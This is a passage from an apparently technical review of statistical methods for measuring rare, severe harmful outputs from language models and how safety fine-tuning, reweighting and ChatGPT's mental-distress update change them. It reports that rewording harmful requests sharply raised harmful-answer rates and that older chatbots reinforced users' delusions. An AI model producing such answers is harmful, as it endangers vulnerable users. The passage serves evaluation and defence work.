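| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 0.089 | 0.272 | 0.494 | 0.726 | 0.827 | 0.947 | 95.7% |

The chance constraint gives lower harm than undefended fine-tuning at every percentile, but the gap is widest in the upper middle of the distribution. It is 0.21 at the 75th percentile, 0.16 at the 90th and 0.05 at the 99th. Linear interpolation between the reported percentiles suggests that the mean fell by about 0.13 and the mean of the worst 10% by about 0.11. A comparison of averages would therefore also have shown this effect, as would the headline harm rate, which fell by 20.6 percentage points.

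The gap narrows at the top partly because the scale ends at 1 and the undefended model's worst answers are close to it. The score also measures how likely an answer is to be harmful, not how harmful it is. An insult and a recipe for a bomb could both score 0.99, so these percentiles can't show whether the most severe answers became milder.

The new method is harder to tell apart from the best earlier ones. Its harm rate and 90th percentile are within the run-to-run variation of SafeLoRA's. At the 99th percentile it looks clearly better (0.947 against 0.970, with standard deviations of about 0.005), but only about seven of the 700 prompts lie beyond that percentile, and SafeLoRA has the lower 99th percentile on the other two tasks. On mathematics, both SafeLoRA and AsFT have lower harm at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, which contradicts Entesari and Fazlyab's claim that their method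 "consistently wins across high-tail statistics". On the larger Qwen model, both also have a lower 90th percentile on all three tasks.

### Where the harm rate hides a worse tail

The tail figures are more useful when compared with those from before fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab want fine-tuning to leave the model as safe as it was, and they conclude that its safety profile stays essentially intact. That conclusion does not seem to hold for the smaller Qwen model on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, its harm rate was 35.0% and its 90th percentile was 0.738.

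| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Harm rate, no defence | Harm rate, chance constraint | 90th percentile, no defence | 90th percentile, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.0% | 38.6% | 0.877 | 0.837 |
| 10% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 0.889 | 0.845 |
| 25% | 60.5% | 40.4% | 0.938 | 0.845 |
| 50% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 0.945 | 0.780 |

With 5% harmful data, fine-tuning raised the harm rate by 12.0 points without the chance constraint and by 3.6 points with it, so the constraint prevented 70% of the increase. It prevented only 29% of the increase in the 90th percentile, which rose by 0.139 without the constraint and by 0.099 with it. The 90th percentile barely varied between runs in this setting. A developer who looked only at the harm rate would have thought the model much better protected than it was.

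The larger Qwen model shows a similar pattern in the main test. After fine-tuning, its harm rate stayed within about one percentage point of the original 54.6%, while the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857, depending on the task. Each rise is only about two standard errors and is based on three runs, but the percentile rose on all three tasks.

The starting point was not always very safe either. Training on the 5,000 safe answers raised the harm rate from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% in the larger Qwen model. For these two models, a method that holds harm at the starting level leaves it higher than in the original model. In the smaller Qwen model, the same training lowered the harm rate from 43.0% to 35.0% but slightly raised the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. With 700 prompts, those rises are about one to one and a half standard errors, so they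 may be noise.

Another experiment shows a gap between the constraint and actual harm. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their method to a smaller Qwen model after a different defence, Antibody, had cut its harm rate to 20.4%. After fine-tuning on the sentiment task with half the data harmful, the rate was 37.8%, higher than when they started from the less safe model. They suggest that the loss on a fixed set of safe answers doesn't capture all the added safety, and that the threshold probably needed to be tighter for this model.

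### The cost in accuracy

Compared with undefended fine-tuning, the constraint lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by 1.6 points on the sentiment task and raised it by 3.7 points on the news topics task. Each task had only 200 test questions, so neither difference means much.

The chance constraint reduced accuracy on mathematics compared with undefended fine-tuning. When half the data was harmful, undefended fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, while the chance constraint raised it only to 26.7%. SafeLoRA and AsFT ended at about 14%, and Entesari and Fazlyab argue that these two look safe only because they failed to learn the task. The objection is fair, but it may also apply to some of their own runs. Their method's accuracy on mathematics had a standard deviation of 11 points, and in a separate comparison it reached only 14.0%, with an unusually low harm rate of 30.3%.

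The permitted share of severe answers, α, seems to have a surprisingly small effect. On the sentiment task, raising α from 1% to 20% moved the 90th percentile only from 0.704 to 0.730, so adjusting it does not give a developer fine control over the tail.

### Training directly on the worst answers

An older approach is to train on bad answers more than good ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced a method called RA-RLHF. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts and a reward model scores the completions. At first, training uses the whole batch, because a model trained only on failures has no good answers to learn from. It then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring 40% or 20%, depending on the task.

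Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models that had to complete film reviews positively or continue internet text without toxicity. Higher scores are better. On film reviews, RA-RLHF raised GPT-J's average score from 1.01 to 1.24 compared with ordinary RLHF, and its tail score from −1.51 to −1.11. On the toxicity task, GPT-2's average rose from 4.29 to 4.58 and its tail score from 2.44 to 2.83. The tail score rose more than the average in both cases, though these are single runs. A comparison of averages would still have found the improvement.

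The "tail" in these results is the set of prompts that scored worst before the model added any text, such as the opening of a scathing review, rather than the worst share of outputs. The tail effect is therefore an average effect on a group fixed in advance, not a CTATE.

RA-RLHF requires the developer to choose before training what share of answers counts as the worst. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes this share as an input, so that an operator can choose a cautious setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction. During training, the program picks a share at random for each prompt and samples 32 answers. A small extra network predicts the score that separates the worst answers from the rest.

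They define the tail in yet another way. For each test prompt, they sample 64 answers and average the harm scores of the worst share, then average these tail means over all prompts. This can hide a prompt that always produces harmful answers. If 99 prompts always produce a harm score of 1 and one prompt always produces 90, the worst 1% of all outputs has a mean of 90, but the average of the within-prompt tail means is only 1.89. Their measure shows how bad an unlucky answer to a typical prompt is, and it can never exceed the tail mean of the pooled outputs.

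For comparison, Liu and colleagues also used RA-RLHF to train separate copies of a very small model, Pythia-70M, at fixed shares. The table shows the two extremes, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Share used in training | Score on worst 20% | Score on worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Safe answers | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Film reviews | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
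| Film reviews | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, the two models differ by 2.91 points on the worst 20% of answers but by only 0.40 on the worst 80%, so a measure close to the average would have missed most of the difference. On film reviews the ranking reverses, but the scores varied so much between runs that the reversal may be due to chance.

When one set of answers is sorted from worst to best, each fifth must score at least as well as the one before. The safety scores that Liu and colleagues report for four of their five fixed models break this rule by 0.4 to 2.3 points, so the scores at different shares probably don't come from the same answers. In the table, the model trained on the worst 10% breaks the rule by about 0.4 points, while the model trained on the worst 90% follows it. This casts doubt on the difference of 0.40 but not on the difference of 2.91.

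The adjustable model came close to the separately trained ones, with 8.54 on the worst 20% and 9.19 on the worst 80%. But on safety, the fixed model trained on the worst 10% did almost as well at every level, so an operator would have little reason to choose a less cautious setting. The adjustment is useful only where caution has a downside, as it may on film reviews.

Liu and colleagues scored the answers with the same kind of model that guided the training. They also had a separate language model judge safety, and its judgments generally matched the ranking of methods, but they did not use human raters.

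### Whether the worst prompts were the ones that improved

Entesari and Fazlyab gave every model the same 700 prompts but reported only percentiles, which do not show which prompts got less harmful answers. Suppose the answers to three prompts have harm scores of 90, 40 and 10 before a mitigation, and the scores afterwards, from highest to lowest, are 80, 30 and 0. Each prompt's score may have fallen by 10 points, or the first may have fallen from 90 to 0 while the third rose from 10 to 80, and the percentiles would be the same in both cases.

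Only rank invariance, which means that every prompt keeps its place in the ranking, would rule out such a reshuffle, and there is little reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve the ranking. For example, a defence could restore refusals about weapons but introduce a new weakness on medical questions.

Two overall rates can leave great uncertainty about how many cases a change made worse. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) considers an experiment in which the click rate is 50% for both the old and new versions of a page. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Similarly, in the sentiment task, 54.6% of answers were above the harm threshold without the defence and 34.0% with it. From these rates alone, the defence could have worsened the answers to anywhere from zero to 34.0% of prompts. At the upper end, it would have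 improved the answers to 54.6% of prompts.

Two separate distributions also do not determine the size of the effect on the worst-affected individuals, as the bell-curve example in the first section illustrated. Kallus shows that information about groups can at least put a bound on it. On average, the worst-affected tenth of individuals must have fared at least as badly as the worst-affected tenth picked out by group. Suppose a mitigation lowers average harm by 5 points on 90% of requests but raises it by 10 points on the other 10%, which are about medicines. Then harm on the worst-affected tenth of all requests rises by at least 10 points on average, and possibly by much more, because effects also vary among requests about medicines.

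Kallus also shows that the average harm to the worst-affected share can exceed what group averages show by at most the average standard deviation of effects within groups, divided by twice the share. For the worst tenth, this limit is five times the standard deviation. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore gives a limit of 1, the length of the whole scale, which is useless. Narrower groups tighten the limit because effects vary less within them, but economists have only so many recorded characteristics with which to define groups.

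### Repeating each prompt

Testers of AI models can treat every prompt as its own group. They can run both versions of a model on a prompt many times and compare the average harm. With enough runs, they can estimate the average effect on that prompt as precisely as they like. If the models always give the same answer to the same prompt, one run of each is enough. Such a comparison is impossible in a social experiment, because nobody can go through the same two years both with and without job training.

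The effect on a single answer remains unknown. Kallus proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the fraction harmed can be determined only if the outcome never varies within a group under at least one of the two treatments. If both versions of a model answer a prompt harmfully half the time, the fraction of answers that the mitigation "made harmful" could be anything from zero to a half. This probably matters less for AI than for people, because the answers are random draws and nothing links a particular draw from one version to a particular draw from the other. A user's risk depends on how often the model answers that prompt harmfully, which the tester can measure.

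Because answers vary randomly between runs, a tester who picks out the worst prompts from one run can mistake regression to the mean for improvement. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 1. One run gives about ten 90s. If the tester repeats those ten prompts with the same model, their average falls to about 1.9, so a mitigation that does nothing would appear to have fixed the worst cases. The tester can avoid this by choosing the worst prompts from one set of the old model's answers, then measuring the effect on fresh answers from both models. Chaudhary and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their tail from the text of the prompts, so their results are evidence that the hardest prompts improved more than the average one.

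Noise also exaggerates the mitigation's harm on the worst-affected prompts. Suppose a model answers every prompt harmfully half the time, with or without the mitigation. If each version answers each prompt 64 times, the estimated effect on a prompt has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The tenth of prompts with the worst estimates would then appear to have become about 15 points worse on average. Using half of the answers to choose those prompts and the other half to measure the effect removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

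Sampling 64 answers per prompt from each of two models would mean generating and scoring 89,600 answers for the 700 prompts. That is affordable with an automated judge, and enough to find prompts on which a harmful answer has become common. It would reveal much less about a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, because 64 answers have less than a 1% chance of including one.

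## Harmful outputs too rare for ordinary testing

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it samples few answers per prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a collection for testing refusals, to five small open models from 2024 and 2025. The requests contained no tricks for getting around safety training.

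Each model first generated one "greedy" answer per request, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. It then generated 10,000 answers per request with ordinary random variation. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
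|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the greedy test, where each gave harmful answers to five requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had failed on ten percentage points more of the requests than Qwen. Which model looks safer depends on when the tester stops, because Llama had failed on fewer requests than Qwen until each had given about 1,000 answers.

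The last column counts a request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as a request that produces 5,000, so it doesn't show how often a model gives harmful answers. It is also very sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% implies that the judge wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, but the error rate may be higher for models that refuse in a different style.

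### The tail across prompts and the tail within one prompt

Suppose model A always gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while model B gives a harmful answer to any prompt 1% of the time. Only B's harmful answers are in the tail of every prompt's answers.

If a tester takes one random answer to each of 1,000 requests, both models produce about ten harmful answers and have about the same worst-1% mean. A CTATE on these answers measures the pooled tail, which mixes variation across prompts with variation within them. Greedy answers remove the variation within prompts, so the CTATE then measures only the tail across prompts, and Model B could look perfectly safe.

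For users who ask once, A and B are equally risky. But someone who sends B the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, while repeating a request to A doesn't raise the chance of harm. Researchers also study these two cases separately. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces the estimation of low probabilities over many inputs to Wu and Hilton, and treats repeated answers to a fixed request as a separate line of work.

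The wording of a request also strongly affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 requests 25 times each, without trying to make them better at drawing out harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but the pattern held in fresh samples. In 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. A mitigation tested on only one wording of each request could therefore look much more effective than it is.

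### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the change. Here the answers come from a less safe variant of the model. For one request, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the variant gives it, and h(x) a score of 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others. After k answers from the variant, the estimated probability of harm is

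(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) gives little weight to answers that the variant produces much more often than the original. The estimate is right on average, as long as the variant can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose, as an ideal case, that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the variant does so half the time, with the different harmful answers in the same proportions for both models. Each harmful answer from the variant then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the variant would be harmful, which gives an estimate of 0.0001 for the original model's rate of harmful answers, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need five million answers to be as precise, and 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

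In practice the weights vary a lot, so the reduction in answers needed is much smaller. Angell and colleagues report that 500 to 1,000 answers from the variant matched 10,000 ordinary ones, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. Pushing the variant harder towards harm produces more harmful answers but also moves it further from the original, so the researchers searched for settings that would keep the estimates stable.

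The comparison is less convincing for the rarest harms, because 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to give a reliable reference value. If the true probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 is harmful. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful ordinary answers, which were about four-fifths of the requests for Olmo. This also biases the reference values upwards. If a request's true probability is one in 100,000 and it stays in the comparison, its reference value is at least one in 10,000, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low.

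Developers can use the same weights to estimate severity, although the published tests use a yes-or-no score. In the tail-mean formula from the first section, a developer could replace h(x) with the amount by which an answer's harm score exceeds the threshold b. That would give a tail mean for shares too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

### Separate estimates for two systems

To measure a mitigation's effect, the developer needs estimates for the model with and without it. If each estimate uses its own variant, differences between the variants can be mistaken for the mitigation's effect.

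Suppose half the probability of harm, 0.00005, comes from a style of answer that the variant gives once in 100,000 times. A sample of 500 answers misses that style 99.5% of the time, and the estimate is then about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of cases, one such answer adds 0.01 to the estimate, a hundred times the true probability. The estimate is therefore right on average but nearly always too low. If the mitigated model's variant has such a rare style and the unmitigated model's does not, a useless mitigation will usually appear to halve the harm.

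A safer design draws one set of answers from a mixture of both variants and reweights it twice, once with each variant's probabilities. The judge scores each answer once, and both estimates include the same rare styles. For a filter on finished answers, the developer can use the same sample and count only the harmful answers that the filter lets through.

False alarms distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. In the ideal example, the original model nearly always refuses and the variant refuses half the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one refusal among 500 answers for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 0.004, which is 40 times the true probability. People should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights.

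An estimate of zero means only that the sample contained no harmful answers. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was zero, but for a rewording of the same request it was 14%. If a developer drops requests whose estimates are zero after the mitigation, the comparison loses the requests on which the mitigation may have worked best.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to become harmful. This removes the problem of mismatched variants, but it still requires a way to recognise those answers early. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this is hard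 to learn, since an event with probability μ occurs on average only once in 1/μ ordinary attempts.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

With ordinary sampling and a yes-or-no harm score, the tail effect is easy to calculate. If r₀ and r₁ are the rates of harmful outputs without and with the mitigation, and the worst share s is at least as large as both, then

CTATE(s) = (r₁ − r₀)/s

Testing the tail effect is therefore the same as testing the difference between two rates. For rare harms, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each arm has about

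n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁)/(r₀ − r₁)²

outputs. For a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the first factor is 7.84 and the second is 60,000, which gives about 470,000 outputs per arm.

| Rate without the mitigation | Rate with it | Outputs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 47 million |
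| 10 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 15 million |

In each of the first three rows, the developer can expect about 47 harmful outputs without the mitigation and 24 with it. The precision depends almost entirely on those counts. Detecting a mitigation that eliminated the harm would take fewer outputs, about 78,000 per arm at a starting rate of one in 10,000.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, each 470,000-output arm will contain about 470 false alarms alongside the 47 or 24 real cases. The chance of detecting the effect then falls from 80% to about 11%, and restoring it would take nearly seven million outputs per arm. Having people review the 1,000 or so flagged outputs would be far cheaper, but it wouldn't find harmful outputs that the judge missed.

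The outputs also need to come from enough different prompts. A tester could get about 470,000 outputs by asking for 1,500 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. That may be enough to measure the effect on those requests, but it is still a sample of only 313 for harmful requests in general. Importance sampling could reduce the 470,000 to between 24,000 and 47,000 if the reported reduction also held for comparisons, which nobody seems to have tested.

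### Forecasting from the worst requests

When even this is too expensive, the remaining option is to extrapolate. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three families of distributions. An analyst can fit one of these to the most extreme observations and use it to predict even more extreme values.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to the tail across prompts. For each request they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test set:

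log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ. Extending the line predicts the worst request's score in a larger deployment. In practice, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks −log p by a constant factor.

The table shows a hypothetical mitigation tested on 1,000 requests. The first two rows are measurements and the last two extend the pattern.

| Top share of requests | Harm probability without the mitigation | Harm probability with it |
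|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 560 |

The mitigation looks safer at both levels within the test but more dangerous at both levels beyond it, because the probability of harm rises more steeply towards the worst requests with the mitigation than without it. The developer can't tell from 1,000 requests whether the curves really cross.

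Jones and colleagues could measure probabilities this small only because they mostly used the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from a model's internal probabilities. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted the whole distribution instead of the tail. With 1,000 test requests, the error was about 1.3 orders of magnitude. They report that 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

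Sampling real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for useful instructions gave much smaller errors, a factor of about 1.5. But the probabilities in that test were higher, and the deployments had at most 10,000 requests.

Halving a probability changes it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so two separate forecasts would rarely reveal the change unless their errors mostly cancelled. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models would write the single most effective harmful request on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. Forecasts like these might distinguish a very strong mitigation from a weak one, but probably not a moderate mitigation from none.

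The method assumes that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail. Attackers who adapt to a mitigation violate the first assumption. The method uses the Gumbel family, the one that makes the line straight, partly because of an analogy with how language models improve with more training.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk on new requests, but without extrapolating. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% to estimate the distribution of risk, and accurately predicted the highest risk in the rest. However, both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this was a much easier test than predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests.

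### Extreme value methods for treatment effects

Econometricians have adapted extreme value theory to estimate treatment effects directly. Chen and Yen's estimator for the ordinary CTATE needs observations in the tail, while these methods extend the tail beyond the data. For heavy-tailed outcomes, which have no upper limit and become rarer only slowly as they grow, the main formula is

Q(1 − t) ≈ (s/t)^γ × Q(1 − s)

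Here s is a share with enough observations to measure, such as 1%, and t is a much smaller share. The tail index γ describes how slowly extreme values become rarer as they get larger, and a larger γ means a heavier tail. A common way to estimate γ is to divide each value above a threshold by that threshold, then average the logarithms of the results.

Suppose an AI agent makes payments, and harm is the money it loses. Without a mitigation, the worst 1% of losses start at $100 and γ is 0.3. With it, they start at $80 and γ is 0.4. The mitigation therefore lowers the 99th-percentile loss but doubles the one-in-a-million loss, from about $1,600 to about $3,200. The doubling depends on the difference of 0.1 in γ, which would be barely significant with 10,000 payments per arm because its standard error would be about 0.05.

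*Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (2023) defines the effect to be estimated as the change in the tail's shape. In one of its examples, the treated group has a lower mean than the control group but a higher tail index (0.2 against 0.1), so sufficiently extreme events are more common with treatment.

*Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effect of college on very high wages from data on 805 men, 432 of whom had attended. Only about four men in each group are above the 99th percentile, so the estimate there relies heavily on extrapolation. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) let the effect vary with people's characteristics and found it was larger for people with higher cognitive test scores.

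When treatment is not randomly assigned, these methods assume that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding and that every kind of person could have been in either group. A randomised test of a mitigation meets both conditions by design, but it still relies on the assumptions about the tail, which fit AI harm scores poorly.

A score capped at 10 or 100 cannot have a heavy tail, and the formula above would eventually predict scores beyond the maximum. Li and Castro-Camilo's method also allows light and bounded tails. But if many outputs already get the maximum score, extrapolating severity adds nothing, and it is more useful to measure how often outputs reach that maximum. Extreme value methods are better suited to harms measured in money, people affected or hours of disruption.

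Wang, Cai and colleagues also assume that, far enough into the tail, each quantile is a linear function of the characteristics. Under a further mild condition, this implies that everyone in the same arm has the same tail index. For a chatbot, extreme answers would have to become rarer with increasing severity at the same rate for questions about cooking as for those about weapons. That is hard to believe, though pooling the requests makes the index easier to estimate in small samples.

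In Li and Castro-Camilo's simulations, the estimates were uncertain even under favourable conditions. With 1,000 observations and a correct model of who received treatment, the typical error at the one-in-1,000 level was about 43% of the true effect. The most extreme level they tested was about one in 1,400, barely beyond the data. A developer who wanted to estimate the effect at the one-in-a-million level from the same number of observations would have to extrapolate to outputs about 700 times rarer than that.

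### Choosing the extreme requests in advance

In *CTE2*, Miao, Chen and Li estimate the conditional tail expectation treatment effect, which is not a CTATE despite the similar name. They define the tail by a characteristic measured before treatment and average the outcomes of everyone beyond a high threshold on that characteristic. For a chatbot, this could be the average effect of a mitigation on the 0.1% of requests that a classifier rates as riskiest before the model answers.

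This approach avoids the problem of the worst outputs coming from different requests in each arm, because the mitigation cannot change which requests count as extreme. But it misses severely harmful answers to requests that looked harmless.

Miao and colleagues estimate the average outcome at a very small share t by measuring it at a moderate share s and multiplying by (s/t)^γ, separately for each arm. The method requires heavy-tailed outcomes with a tail index γ below one half, and a link between the characteristic and the outcome that persists at the extremes. In their simulations, the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often when the chance of treatment depended on two characteristics instead of one.

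A mitigation can break that link. Suppose it refuses the riskiest 0.1% of requests and does nothing else. With the mitigation, average harm among the riskiest 5% of requests is 10, and γ is 0.3. Extrapolating to the riskiest 0.05% multiplies that average by about 4, which gives a prediction of 40. The true average is close to zero because the model refuses all of those requests.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a filter blocks harmful requests in ordinary language but misses a kind of coded request that makes up one in 50,000 requests. A test set of 1,000 has a 2% chance of containing one. Without one, the worst outputs in the test come from requests that got past the filter for other reasons, and their pattern can't be used to predict the harm from coded requests. Before the filter was added, both ordinary and coded requests may have produced harmful answers, so the worst outputs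 in the test were a better guide to the far tail. The same extrapolation can therefore work without the filter but fail with it.

A developer can check part of this by fitting the tail to a small sample from each arm and comparing the forecast with results from a sample 10 or 100 times larger. Agreement in both arms would support the method over that range. But failures like the coded requests may appear only when the sample grows another hundredfold, so the developer also has to search for them deliberately.

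## ChatGPT's answers to users in mental distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in mental distress. The update targeted conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide or self-harm, and conversations in which a user seems to rely on the chatbot at the expense of relationships or obligations. These conversations account for less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's messages, but a bad answer in one can do serious harm.

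### The reported figures

The table gives the main results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). An undesired answer is one that falls short of the company's guidelines in any way.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
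| Fall in undesired answers in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| August model's pass rate on hard tests | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| October model's pass rate on hard tests | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) cites 800 million weekly users for that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

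Automated systems graded the hard tests, which had more than 1,000 conversations in each category. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded about 1,800 answers for the last row, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which predates GPT-5, so some of the improvement they saw may have come with the original release of GPT-5.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of answers. How good that is depends on how many answers they called undesired. They would agree by chance on 50% of answers if each called half undesired, and on 68% if each called a fifth undesired. But random grading errors tend to make an improvement look smaller rather than create one. Two graders who each err 15% of the time agree on about 74% of answers, and they would report a true fall in undesired answers from 50% to 12% as a fall from 50% to 23%.

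Outside testers also found less harmful behaviour in newer models. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per answer as GPT-5. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models.

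### The change in the overall average

If p is a category's share of messages, r the rate of undesired answers before the update and f the relative fall, the rate over all messages falls by p × r × f. OpenAI did not publish r, but it cannot exceed 100%. The largest possible change is therefore

0.01% × 0.65 + 0.05% × 0.65 + 0.03% × 0.80 = 0.063%

Even if every answer in the three categories had been undesired in August, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.063 percentage points, or about six answers in 10,000. If a tenth had been undesired, the rate would have fallen by six in 100,000. Some messages belong to more than one category, so the true change is even smaller.

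If the rate of undesired answers within the three categories falls from 10% to 3%, and 1% of all other answers are undesired for milder reasons, a randomised test would need the number of answers per arm shown in the table for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Every undesired answer in the three categories is counted as severe.

| What the tester compares | Answers to collect | Answers to grade |
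|---|---|---|
| All undesired answers | 40 million | 40 million |
| Severe answers only (the tail) | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| Undesired answers within the three categories | 220,000 | 200 |

The overall average is useless for detecting the change here, because random variation in the milder failures hides it. A tail comparison detects it far better, but still requires scoring 230,000 answers accurately.

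### Measuring the risky group alone

The last row is a good argument against estimating tails at all. If a developer can identify the risky conversations in advance, the average effect within that group is simpler to estimate and explain. Clinicians can read 200 answers from each version. Nobody has to choose a tail share, and the result shows which kind of conversation improved. This is probably the better method for risks that developers already know about and can detect.

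However, detection is harder than assumed in the table. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 90 of 100,000 messages are risky, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 81 risky messages and about 100 harmless ones, so more than half of the messages labeled "risky" would be harmless.

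The mitigation can also change which conversations are in the group. Suppose 100 conversations show signs of crisis under the old model, and 20 of them get a bad answer. The new model calms half of these users before they reach that point, so only 50 conversations show signs of crisis. Those 50 are the hardest, and 15 of them get a bad answer. The failure rate has risen from 20% to 30%, although the number of failures has fallen from 20 to 15. A developer can avoid this by defining the group from what users wrote before either model answered, but many conversations show no sign of risk at that stage.

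An average over a group of questions can also hide a tail within the group. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to three OpenAI models, 100 times each. On the six questions that clinicians had rated riskiest, GPT-5.1 answered directly 13.7% of the time on average. Nearly all of those direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time.

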